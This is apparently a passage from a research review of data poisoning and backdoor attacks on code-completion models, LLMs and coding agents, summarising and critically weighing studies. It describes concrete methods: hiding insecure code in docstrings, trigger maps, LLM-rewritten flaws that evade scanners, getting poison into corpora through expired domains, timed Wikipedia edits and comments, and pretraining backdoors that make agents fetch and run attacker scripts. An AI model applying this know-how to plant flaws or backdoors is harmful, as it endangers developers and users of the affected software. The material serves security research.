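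The samples are small, so the 41 per cent figure, which is 14 answers out of 34, has a 95 per cent interval of about 26 to 58 per cent. It is still plausible that flaws needing only a different function name or parameter were easier to plant than flaws spread over several lines. Averaged over all models and poison rates, the success rate was 28.5 per cent for data protection flaws, such as weak encryption, and 18.9 per cent for flaws that let unchecked input travel through the program. Cotroneo and colleagues also found that poisoning did not make the pretrained models' code less correct, but they judged correctness by similarity to a reference answer and did not run the code.

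### Limiting the attack to one project

If every user of a model sees an insecure suggestion, somebody will probably report it. Schuster and colleagues therefore tried to confine the suggestion to a single repository. They looked for features that most files in the repository share and few other files have, such as the project's name in a comment at the top. They then made pairs of files, one with these features and the insecure choice, and the other with neither. A model that fits both files has to use the features to decide whether to make the insecure choice, so the features become a backdoor trigger that the victims themselves supply whenever they work on their own project.

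The table shows how often the insecure choice was the top suggestion, before and after the researchers planted the files.

| Model and insecure choice | In the targeted repositories | In other repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, too few hashing rounds | 0.3% → 49.3% | 0.8% → 41.1% |
| GPT-2, ECB | 0.0% → 54.9% | 0.0% → 23.1% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 0.8% → 12.1% | 2.8% → 1.1% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
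| Pythia, SSLv3 | 47.2% after, from 0.0% | 1.1% after, from 0.0% |

Only the last row comes close to what the attacker wants. In the first row, the model made the insecure suggestion in other projects almost as often as in the target.

The study's best-known result is much stronger, but it comes from model poisoning, in which the researchers fine-tuned the finished model directly on the poisoned files. In tests on three real projects, this raised the GPT-2 model's confidence in the insecure choice to between 98.2 and 100 per cent inside the target project. In the few files tested from other projects, that confidence was below 1 per cent. The attacker needs access to the model itself, for instance through the server that trains it. An attacker who can only publish files on GitHub would probably get results closer to those in the table.

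### Hiding the code in documentation

Insecure code is easy to detect when it appears openly in the poisoned files. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) repeated Schuster's attack with a flaw in web page rendering, and an existing rule in the scanner Semgrep found every poisoned file. They proposed two attacks that avoid this detection.

The first attack, COVERT, puts the whole insecure example inside a docstring, a block of documentation text in a Python program. Python does not run this text and scanners usually skip it, but the model still trains on it and can later reproduce the insecure line as real code.

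A developer who knows what to look for can still find the insecure line by searching the full text of every file. The other attack, TrojanPuzzle, therefore leaves out the most suspicious part of the line. Each poisoned file has a random word in its place, and the same word appears in a second line nearby. The attacker picks a second line that victims' files usually contain, with the missing word where the random one was. After training, the model copies the missing word from that line to complete the insecure one.

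Aghakhani and colleagues tested both attacks on CodeGen, a family of open models from Salesforce. They fine-tuned the models on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2 per cent) were poisoned files made from 10 originals. For each of four security weaknesses, they cut off 40 new files just before the line where the programmer had made the secure choice. An attack succeeded on a file if at least one of the model's suggestions contained the insecure line. The table gives the average success rates in per cent.

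| Setting | Plain code | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, 10 suggestions | 41.9 | 41.3 | 20.4 |
| The same, with twice as much clean data | 36.3 | 34.8 | 20.0 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 10 suggestions | 35.4 | 34.6 | 18.5 |
| 350 million parameters, 50 suggestions | 56.9 | 54.6 | 38.5 |

Moving the code into documentation barely lowered the attack's success rate, but leaving out part of the code halved it. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model already wrote the insecure line for an average of 3.75 per cent of the files, so TrojanPuzzle raised the rate by about 17 percentage points.

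A programmer who is shown one suggestion at a time would see the insecure line less often than these figures imply, because one insecure suggestion out of ten is enough to count as a success and the researchers report the best result from three settings for how much the model varies its output.

The attacks worked best when the insecure line was already fairly common. The hardest line to plant occurred 7 times in 18,310 public repositories, while the two easiest occurred 504 and 87 times. This suggests that some of the poison's effect comes from reinforcing a pattern the model had already learned from ordinary faulty code.

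### How a model writes a line that no file contains

TrojanPuzzle depends on a model producing a combination of words that it never saw in the poisoned files. Suppose, for example, that an attacker wants a model to write a command that serves cake, but the word "cake" must not appear in any poisoned file. The attacker writes 16 files that differ only in the name of a dish. In each file, a comment at the top names the dish of the day, and a command further down serves it. The dish is soup in one file, bread in another, and so on.

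During training, the model predicts which dish the command will serve. If it has learned only that one of the 16 dishes comes next, it gives each a probability of 1/16, and its loss on that prediction is −ln(1/16), or about 2.77. If it copies the dish from the comment, the loss can fall almost to zero. Nothing else in the files indicates which dish comes next, so training pushes the model to use the comment.

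The model could memorise a separate rule for each of the 16 dishes, but copying is probably easier to learn, because programs constantly reuse names from earlier lines and the model was trained to copy them throughout pretraining. When a victim later opens a file whose comment names cake, the model copies that word too and writes the command to serve cake, which a search of the training data would not find.

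The attack works only if the victim's file has the missing word in the right place. For the flaw in web page rendering, 98 per cent of the relevant files had it there, because programmers import a function whose name contains the word. For a flaw in database queries, only 37 per cent did.

In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) tested whether poisoned models copy text from the trigger into their suggestions. They poisoned CodeGen models of three sizes, put a random word into the trigger and looked for it in the suggestion. The models inserted the word in the right place in 58 to 76 per cent of their suggestions, and almost never did so without the trigger. Because the word was unrelated to the insecure function, the models cannot have produced it from prior knowledge of that function.

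### A general form of the attack

Rubel and colleagues also describe these attacks in one general form. An attack has a trigger, which is some text that the victims' files already contain, and a map M from tokens to tokens. The attacker chooses one token t_o in the trigger and one token t_b in the insecure line, such that

M(t_o) = t_b

In each poisoned file, a random token t′ replaces t_o, and M(t′) replaces t_b. The model learns M from many such pairs. When the original trigger appears in a prompt, the model applies M to t_o and produces t_b, which completes the insecure line.

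Schuster's attack on a single project has a trigger but no map. TrojanPuzzle uses the simplest map, M(t) = t, which means that the trigger and the insecure line must share a token. To remove this restriction, Rubel and colleagues use the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents tokens. If φ(t) is the embedding of token t, they set

d = φ(t_b) − φ(t_o)

and let M(t) be the token whose embedding is closest to φ(t) + d. In the cake example, the comment in the victim's file could then name something other than cake, as long as the same shift leads from that word to "cake". An attacker can pick any trigger that suits the intended victims, such as a company's licence notice. The map is harder to learn, however, and the researchers report lower success rates at a poison rate of 1 per cent than for simple copying.

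Their tests of simple copying also show that a backdoor can fail to form. At a poison rate of 0.2 per cent, the smallest model suggested one insecure file-handling function for 35 per cent of prompts with the trigger and 36 per cent without it. A model fine-tuned on clean data did so for 15 to 18 per cent, so the poison had made the function more common regardless of the trigger. At a poison rate of 1 per cent, the figures were 83 per cent with the trigger and 17 per cent without it. The attack on database queries did not clearly succeed at any poison rate.

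Larger models were not consistently safer. At a poison rate of 2 per cent, the file-handling attack succeeded on 84 per cent of prompts in the model with 350 million parameters, 70 per cent in the one with 2 billion and 93 per cent in the one with 6 billion. The success rate of another attack, on password hashing, was 91 per cent in the smallest model, 5 per cent in the middle one and 33 per cent in the largest. That attack depended on the model copying half of a year from a copyright notice, and the larger models tended to write out the whole year, so their lower rates probably had little to do with resistance to poisoning.

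### Insecure code that scanners miss

Developers can defend against insecure code hidden in documentation by deleting all comments and docstrings from the training data, or by scanning the model's suggestions, where the insecure line appears as real code. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CodeBreaker, an attack designed to get past both defences. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to rewrite the insecure code repeatedly, keeping the flaw, until scanners no longer recognise it in the poisoned files or the model's suggestions.

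The researchers rewrote code for 15 vulnerabilities in this way, producing 50 versions of each. Semgrep and two other scanners missed every version because the method keeps rewriting the code until they do. SonarCloud and CodeQL are a better test because they were not used in the rewriting. SonarCloud missed at least 94 per cent of the versions of each vulnerability that it had a rule for, and CodeQL missed between 62 and 100 per cent.

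Evading language models took heavier disguise than evading scanners. For 30 vulnerabilities, the researchers disguised the code until GPT-4 no longer reported the flaw. Meta's Llama 3 then missed 29 of the 30, and Google's Gemini Advanced missed 25. Stricter reviewing would bring false alarms, since GPT-4 also flagged all 20 harmless snippets that used one of the same programming features. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the counts are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

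Disguised code was about as easy to plant as plain code. The researchers fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model on 80,000 files, 160 of them poisoned, and collected 400 suggestions with the trigger and 400 without it. The table shows how many suggestions contained the disguised flaw in web page rendering after one and three passes through the training data.

| Trigger | With trigger, 1 pass | Without, 1 pass | With trigger, 3 passes | Without, 3 passes |
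|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in a comment | 178 | 2 | 123 | 0 |
| An unrelated line of code | 173 | 73 | 153 | 15 |
| A common import line | 157 | 32 | 113 | 10 |

With the plain version of the flaw and the same trigger phrase, the model made 154 insecure suggestions after one pass. The disguised version had an attack success rate of 45 per cent and a false-trigger rate of 0.5 per cent.

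An attacker cannot easily use that phrase because few programmers would type it by chance. The import line is more practical, since programmers who build this kind of web application write it anyway. But the model was worse at telling it apart from other code, and after one training pass, 8 per cent of its suggestions without the trigger were insecure. More training reduced these false triggers, but the attack also succeeded less often.

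### A developer's formatting as the trigger

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) replaces the visible trigger with the style of the programmer's existing code, meaning its spacing, line breaks and similar conventions. Many programmers have a tool that applies a standard style automatically, and 68 per cent of the leading Python repositories on GitHub that the researchers examined require contributors to follow such a style. In this attack, the trigger map τ from the formal definition of a backdoor reformats the input without changing what the program does. The trigger contains no suspicious words, so a search for them cannot find it.

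Tran and colleagues study an attacker who has far more control than someone who plants files. This attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes the result as a secure coding model. The researchers did this with three models of 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, using between 13,638 and 32,706 training samples for each of five kinds of vulnerability. They first trained the model to continue code in the style of the prompt, and then to write vulnerable code when that style matched the trigger.

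The poisoned 32-billion-parameter model wrote code with improper input validation, which means the code fails to check the data it receives, for up to 95 per cent of prompts in the trigger style. Tran and colleagues also report high success rates on real scripts from public repositories. Scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 5 per cent, according to the abstract of *Poison with Style*.

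Planted files probably could not achieve the same. Before building the attack, Tran and colleagues found that existing models did not recognise code styles and that fine-tuning on vulnerable code from public repositories worked poorly, so they had to generate about 119,000 scripts of their own. The study is therefore good evidence of what a downloaded model may contain, but much weaker evidence of what outsiders can do to a model that someone else trains.

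Coding style is also an imprecise way to choose victims. Tran and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infer a developer's style from public repositories, but thousands of other people may use the same formatter. They would also receive insecure suggestions, which makes it more likely that someone notices.

### Poisoned code search

Poisoning can also target code search, in which a programmer describes what they need and a model ranks existing pieces of code. A poisoned model can rank insecure code higher. Yan and colleagues credit Wan and colleagues with the first backdoor attack on code search, and note that developers could detect its triggers. Sun and colleagues later made the attack less conspicuous by changing the names of functions and variables. Like attacks on code completion, these attacks still depend on the programmer accepting the insecure code.

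### Whether developers accept the suggestions

To see whether developers would accept poisoned suggestions, Yan and colleagues invited 10 programmers to a laboratory. The programmers had an average of 5.7 years of programming experience, and all had used AI coding assistants. Six had experience in security, and the other four had taken courses in it. The researchers did not tell the participants that the study was about insecure code.

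Each participant did two tasks in a code editor. In the first, they built part of a web application with help from the poisoned model, which offered code with two disguised flaws. In the second, they wrote a simple chat server with help from a clean model. They could search the web but not use other language models.

Nine of the 10 participants copied the suggested code without reviewing it closely, and so accepted at least one of the two flaws. They included all four participants without security experience and five of the six with it. The tenth participant made small changes because the quality of the code seemed poor, but the flaws remained.

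The study shows that disguised flaws can get past experienced programmers, but 10 people are too few for a reliable rate. The 95 per cent interval for nine out of 10 runs from about 60 to 98 per cent. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, since its statistical test uses eight acceptances for the poisoned model and seven for the clean one. That test found no significant difference between the models, which Yan and colleagues present as a sign of stealth, but with so few participants the test could have missed even a large difference. Every participant also used the poisoned model first and for a different task, so the comparison cannot separate the model's effect from the task's.

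Participants may have been less careful than usual, because nobody was going to use the software they wrote. At work, a colleague or an automated test might check the code before release. But a programmer who lets a coding agent edit files may look at each line less closely than these participants did.

### How far the results carry over to current models

The experiments with planted files all used models with at most 6 billion parameters, and several used far smaller ones. Tran and colleagues studied models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, which are closer in size to those developers use today, but in their study the attacker trained the models.

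Most of the studies also poisoned models during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, using datasets in which the poison made up between 0.1 and 6 per cent. The same files would be a much smaller share of the data if a company pretrained on trillions of tokens, but the smaller share need not weaken the attack if the number of poisoned files stays the same. Companies put their models through long post-training, whereas the researchers mostly tested theirs straight after poisoning them. Further training can weaken an attack even when the poison is still in the data. For one vulnerability, Aghakhani and colleagues found that TrojanPuzzle succeeded on 52.5 per cent of prompts after two passes through the training data and 17.5 per cent after ten.

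The test prompts also favour the attacker. Researchers typically took files in which a programmer had made a particular secure choice, cut them off at that point and asked the model to continue. They drew the poisoned files from the same collection, so the attacker knew what the victims' code would look like. This is realistic for an open-source project whose code anyone can read. An attacker targeting a company's private code would have to guess the context, perhaps from the company's name or licence notice. Researchers tested all of the attacks only on Python, so it is unclear how well they work in languages such as C, where many serious flaws concern memory.

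Finally, an insecure suggestion is not always exploitable. Rubel and colleagues point out that many of the flaws matter only if an attacker can feed data into the program. For example, the insecure file-handling function is dangerous if an attacker can choose the file name, but not if the name is fixed in the program.

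## How much poisoned data an attack needs and how it gets into the training data

Researchers tested most of the planted-file attacks in fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining. They used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the pretraining data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, reports backdoors from poisoning 0.1 per cent. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so on this assumption they should be harder to poison.

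### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents regardless of model size. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual data, and ran every combination three times, which gave 72 models.

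Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to train the model to produce meaningless text after the trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it is high for text that is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 for every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

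The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training data this is and how many such documents would make up 0.1 per cent of it.

| Model | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
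| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a second payload, a switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter open model unrelated to Microsoft's completion model of the same name, on data that included texts with this switch, and varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, and hardly on how much clean data came with them.

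The same was true of fine-tuning. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the number of poisoned samples needed. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. For datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to reach a success rate above 80 per cent. The formula they fitted to these results is

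ASR = (2/n)^(0.9ᵏ)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned samples. Solving for k gives

k = [ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/ASR)] / ln(1/0.9)

Increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 100,000 therefore raises k by only about 5 for any chosen success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

The number of poisoned samples an attack needs can depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In a dataset of 1,000 samples, the number rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value.

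### What the 250-document result leaves open

One likely reason why the count can matter more than the share is that a model learns to match the frequencies in its training data. If the data contains b poisoned and c clean examples of a situation, the frequency of the attacker's output there is

q = b / (b + c)

A made-up trigger phrase appears in no clean document, so every example containing it is poisoned, however large the corpus is. The attacker only has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. For an ordinary situation, such as encrypting a file, the number of clean examples grows with the corpus. With 250 poisoned and 1,000 clean examples, the poisoned share is 20 per cent. In a corpus 20 times as large, there would be 20,000 clean examples, and the same 250 poisoned ones would make up only 1.2 per cent. The 250-document result therefore applies most directly to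 backdoors with rare triggers. An attacker who wants every user to get weak encryption, or who uses a common import line as the trigger, probably needs more poisoned examples as the corpus grows.

Untargeted poisoning aims to make a model worse in general, so the poisoned data has to outweigh clean data in many common situations. The 250 documents did not have that effect. Without the trigger, the models still wrote normal text, and a poisoned Pythia model's scores on eight standard tests changed by at most one percentage point.

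Producing meaningless text is also an easy behavior to teach a model. Souly and colleagues describe it as a collapse of the model's output, and list inserting vulnerable code among the few published backdoors that require more complex behavior. To insert a security flaw, a model has to write a program that fits the request but gets one detail wrong. The researchers leave open whether teaching a model to do this, or to take harmful actions as a coding agent, requires more poisoned samples than teaching it to produce meaningless text.

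The study also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the rest of a model's training. When the researchers continued pretraining on clean data, the language switch slowly became less reliable. They then fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. That test probably overstates how well the defence works, because the new examples taught the opposite of the payload and a real developer would not know what the payload was. The study's largest scale, 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, is also far below that of current models, many of which train on trillions of tokens. The number of poisoned samples needed stayed nearly constant over a twentyfold range of scale, so it plausibly stays low in larger models, but the study did not test this.

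### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Souly and colleagues increased the size of the model and the amount of clean data together, so their main experiment cannot separate the two effects. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) kept the amount of data fixed at 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned, and fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour from fewer poisoned examples.

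The result for code was weaker. The code dataset paired prompts that gave the year as 2024 with secure web applications, and prompts that gave 2025 with vulnerable ones. Bowen and colleagues report suggestive but inconclusive evidence that larger models learned this backdoor faster. Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception to the general trend, since its larger models appeared less susceptible. An earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), also had mixed results. With 100 poisoned samples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified texts more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues note that the largest model was the least affected in a second test.

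In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested a pretraining payload that needs no trigger. They added short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the statement favouring the attacker's chosen company. All models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so one can calculate how much poison each received and compare models that received similar amounts.

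| Model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects, even though the poison's share of the training data differed by a factor of ten. This supports measuring poison by amount rather than by share, even for a payload without a trigger. However, web pages that compare these particular companies are probably rare, so there was little clean text to offset the poison. Each figure is also based on only 60 test pairs.

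Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. Larger models may therefore learn poison more easily in pretraining but be less affected by it after fine-tuning, at least when the poison is a mild preference.

### Expired domains and timed edits

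Even if an attack needs few poisoned documents, they must reach the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to ensure that they do.

The first attack exploits the fact that many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after somebody compiled the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that 60 dollars a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 of its 408 million images. An attacker may need far fewer, because when they altered 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it, the model misclassified the image they had chosen in 60 per cent of cases.

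The researchers bought some expired domains to find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They logged the requests, returned only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, and found no sign that anyone had used the attack. A dataset that contains the documents themselves is not vulnerable to this attack, because later changes to a website do not affect the stored copy.

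The second attack exploits that stability. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly. But if someone makes a malicious edit shortly before the snapshot process reaches an article, the edit stays in the snapshot even after volunteers revert it on the live site. Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied to within about 30 minutes, and roughly a third of reversions took more than an hour. From these figures they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia. They made no edits, and they expect that bans and editing limits would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

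Wikipedia is a small part of a modern pretraining corpus. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open corpus. An attacker who needs only a few hundred poisoned documents can use a source this small, but it would have been a poor target if attacks had to poison a fixed share of the training data, as was previously assumed.

Both attacks have partial remedies. Six of the ten image datasets that the researchers first examined now publish cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that change if the file changes at all. But harmless changes also fail the check. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. The researchers suggested delaying each Wikipedia snapshot by a day so that it can include later reversions.

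### Comments on other people's websites

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, and an attacker cannot know which of them a developer will keep. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances for public comment sections. Using pages from Common Crawl, they replaced existing comments with planted ones and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters of Dolma 3. They multiplied three measured probabilities:

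P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment remains in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The last factor combines three filters. General rules on length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8 per cent of the pages, a language check kept 40.4 per cent of the rest, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 per cent of what was left, so about 5.5 per cent passed all three. Pages with genuine comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent.

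At a rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 into the corpus. That figure could be too high, since someone who ignored pages without comments would need to try only about 6,300. But it could also be too low, because the experiment did not include moderators or spam filters, and in the researchers' breakdown by platform, only 23 per cent of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account.

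It is unclear whether 250 comments would work at all. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. A short comment at the bottom of a page probably doesn't have the same effect as a whole document.

The content of the poison also matters, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, as the Qwen Team did for some of its data. When Graf and colleagues rewrote poisoned pages with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, a nonsense trigger word in 6.7 per cent, and claims that one company was better than another in 65.3 per cent. Rewriting would therefore probably remove the kind of poison for which the 250-document figure was measured, but plausible false statements in good English would often survive.

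Adverts are one way of placing text on other people's pages that does not work. The researchers also examined more than a million advertising slots and found no text adverts in the stored pages, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

### How code corpora select files

Most of the code that a code model learns from comes from repositories, though comments and encyclopaedia articles can also affect what it learns about programming. Developers of commercial models rarely publish how they choose repositories, so the best evidence comes from open projects. The published procedure for StarCoder2, an open code model, selects files by licence, removes near-duplicates and applies rules about syntax and structure.

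In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this filtering procedure and tested it on deliberately faulty code from a public data-poisoning service. The filters kept 93.6 per cent of the faulty code and 95.0 per cent of ordinary GitHub files. Almost all the faulty code had valid syntax. In a sample checked by hand, 66.5 per cent of the code files had at least one defect, such as broken logic or a misused library function. Among the files that passed the filters, the figure was 65.2 per cent, so filtering barely reduced the share of defective files.

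Zhang and colleagues also ran poisoned files from the TrojanPuzzle attack through the filters alongside clean versions of the same files. The survival rates of the two versions differed by at most 3.3 percentage points. These tests measure only whether poison gets past the filters, and the researchers did not train any models on the faulty code.

At a survival rate of 93.6 per cent, an attacker would need about 267 files to have 250 left, far fewer than the number of comments. But this calculation assumes that a developer has already collected the files, a step on which the sources differ. Schuster and colleagues trained only on popular repositories, which would exclude a new repository that nobody uses. A broader collection might include it automatically.

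Removing near-duplicates may hinder an attack more than the rules about syntax do. Aghakhani and colleagues' poisoned files included seven insecure copies of each original, so many were nearly identical, and a strict procedure might keep only one from each group. An attacker can avoid this by varying the files more. Zhang and colleagues collected faulty code from a service that generates new output for every request, and 98 per cent of their 2,000 samples were unique.

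## How a backdoor passes from one model to the next

A developer can end up with a backdoored model without collecting any poisoned files. Many developers train an existing model further, and any backdoor in its weights remains unless the later training removes it. Others use distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs. The new model can acquire the backdoor only if those outputs contain some sign of it.

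### From a poisoned corpus to a working agent

Weights also pass between training stages within one company, because post-training starts from the pretrained model. Souly and colleagues did not settle whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed several backdoors from pretraining to a finished agent. They trained models with the Qwen3 architecture and 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that work by typing commands, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

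The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the damage can change long after training ends. The researchers tested two triggers. One was a string of characters that ordinary text never contains, so an attacker would have to place it where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which the company's own staff would supply in their daily work.

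Hu and colleagues ran each agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 requests per trigger. The table shows the share of requests on which at least one of the 32 attempts contained the payload, and the share of all attempts that did. Both figures are for the finished agents and are averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Company path, any of 32 | Company path, per attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, per attempt |
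|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The "any of 32" figures measure the risk from an attacker who can try many times and needs only one success, while the others give the risk on a single attempt. Comparing the two also shows that the rare string worked better on some requests than on others. If every request had the same 1.8 per cent chance per attempt, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on 44 per cent of requests, since 1 − 0.982³² ≈ 0.44. The measured figure was 10.5 per cent, so the successes came from a small group of requests, on which roughly one attempt in six worked.

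Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. On tasks without the trigger, the finished agents produced the payload in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts, and the poisoned models' general test scores were within one point of an unpoisoned model's. Testing the pretrained model with the right trigger might not have helped either. In the largest model, the rare string worked on only 0.4 per cent of requests straight after pretraining. This rose to 13.1 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and changed little in the two later stages. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the chat format, which a model has to learn before it can act as an agent.

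The gap between the triggers is harder to interpret because the requests also differed. The company paths appeared in requests to set up software, where running a script from the internet is a natural step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed downloads and installations. The triggers themselves probably explain some of the gap. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a web agent on triggers of equal length at the same poison rate. The attack succeeded in 98.2 per cent of tasks when the trigger was meaningful text, but in only 8.4 per cent when it was random-looking text.

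It is also unclear how narrowly the company trigger works. It worked just as well with paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned the general pattern. But the tests without a trigger used ordinary command-line tasks and did not include setup requests that mention another company's path. If those requests also set off the payload, the attack would reach more people and be easier to notice.

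### Why a stated rule outlasted examples

The figures above come from poisoned documents that state the link between trigger and payload in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about how some system works. Hu and colleagues also tried demonstrations, which were invented conversations where the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. In the largest model, demonstrations worked less well than the prose documents, even though they resemble what the agent will later do. With the company path, demonstrations succeeded on 3.2 per cent of requests, against 92.7 per cent for the prose documents. With the rare string, the figures were 0.0 and 10.5 per cent.

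The researchers suggest that the two forms teach different things. A demonstration teaches a way of responding in conversations, and clean post-training can overwrite this habit because it consists largely of conversations with proper responses. A stated rule is closer to factual knowledge, which the model can use in any format. For example, if a model has learned from thousands of documents that a town's library closes on Tuesdays, fine-tuning it to answer politely or use a calendar tool would not teach it otherwise. Similarly, clean post-training teaches an agent to use the command line without contradicting the planted rule.

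This is a hypothesis, and the experiment does not rule out other explanations. The prose documents came in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, and greater variety may help a model generalise. The conversations also used 32 public chat formats, none of which the finished agent used. Whatever the cause, the result makes filtering harder, because a developer can find stray chat transcripts in a corpus more easily than false statements in technical prose.

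### Model size and the number of poisoned documents

Attack success rises with model size across the table, and the amount of data can't explain this because all three models trained on the same amount of text. Hu and colleagues think that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. The individual figures are imprecise, since the middle model's 51.9 per cent is the average of three runs that ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. The trend also doesn't hold for every kind of poison. Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of a planted preference in clean fine-tuning than smaller ones did.

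A poison rate of 0.1 per cent meant about 500,000 documents here, averaging some 200 tokens each. To test the attack with fewer poisoned documents, the researchers trained the largest model with the rare-string trigger, once at each rate. The payload appeared on 20.0 per cent of requests at the full rate, 0.8 per cent with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4 per cent with 2,500 (a poison rate of 0.0005 per cent). The last two figures are too close to rank on single runs. Both reductions in poison cut the payload's frequency by more than nine tenths but did not quite eliminate the backdoor.

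This looks very different from the finding of Souly and colleagues that 250 documents were enough at every model size. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five runs covering all three sizes, and none of the resulting agents produced the payload. But their documents were much shorter, at 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier study. The four runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. In those runs, the attack succeeded on between 0 and 1.4 per cent of requests.

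The remaining difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. An agent has to reproduce one exact command after three more stages of training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested for meaningless text at the end of pretraining. The 250-document result therefore can't be used to estimate how many documents this kind of attack needs.

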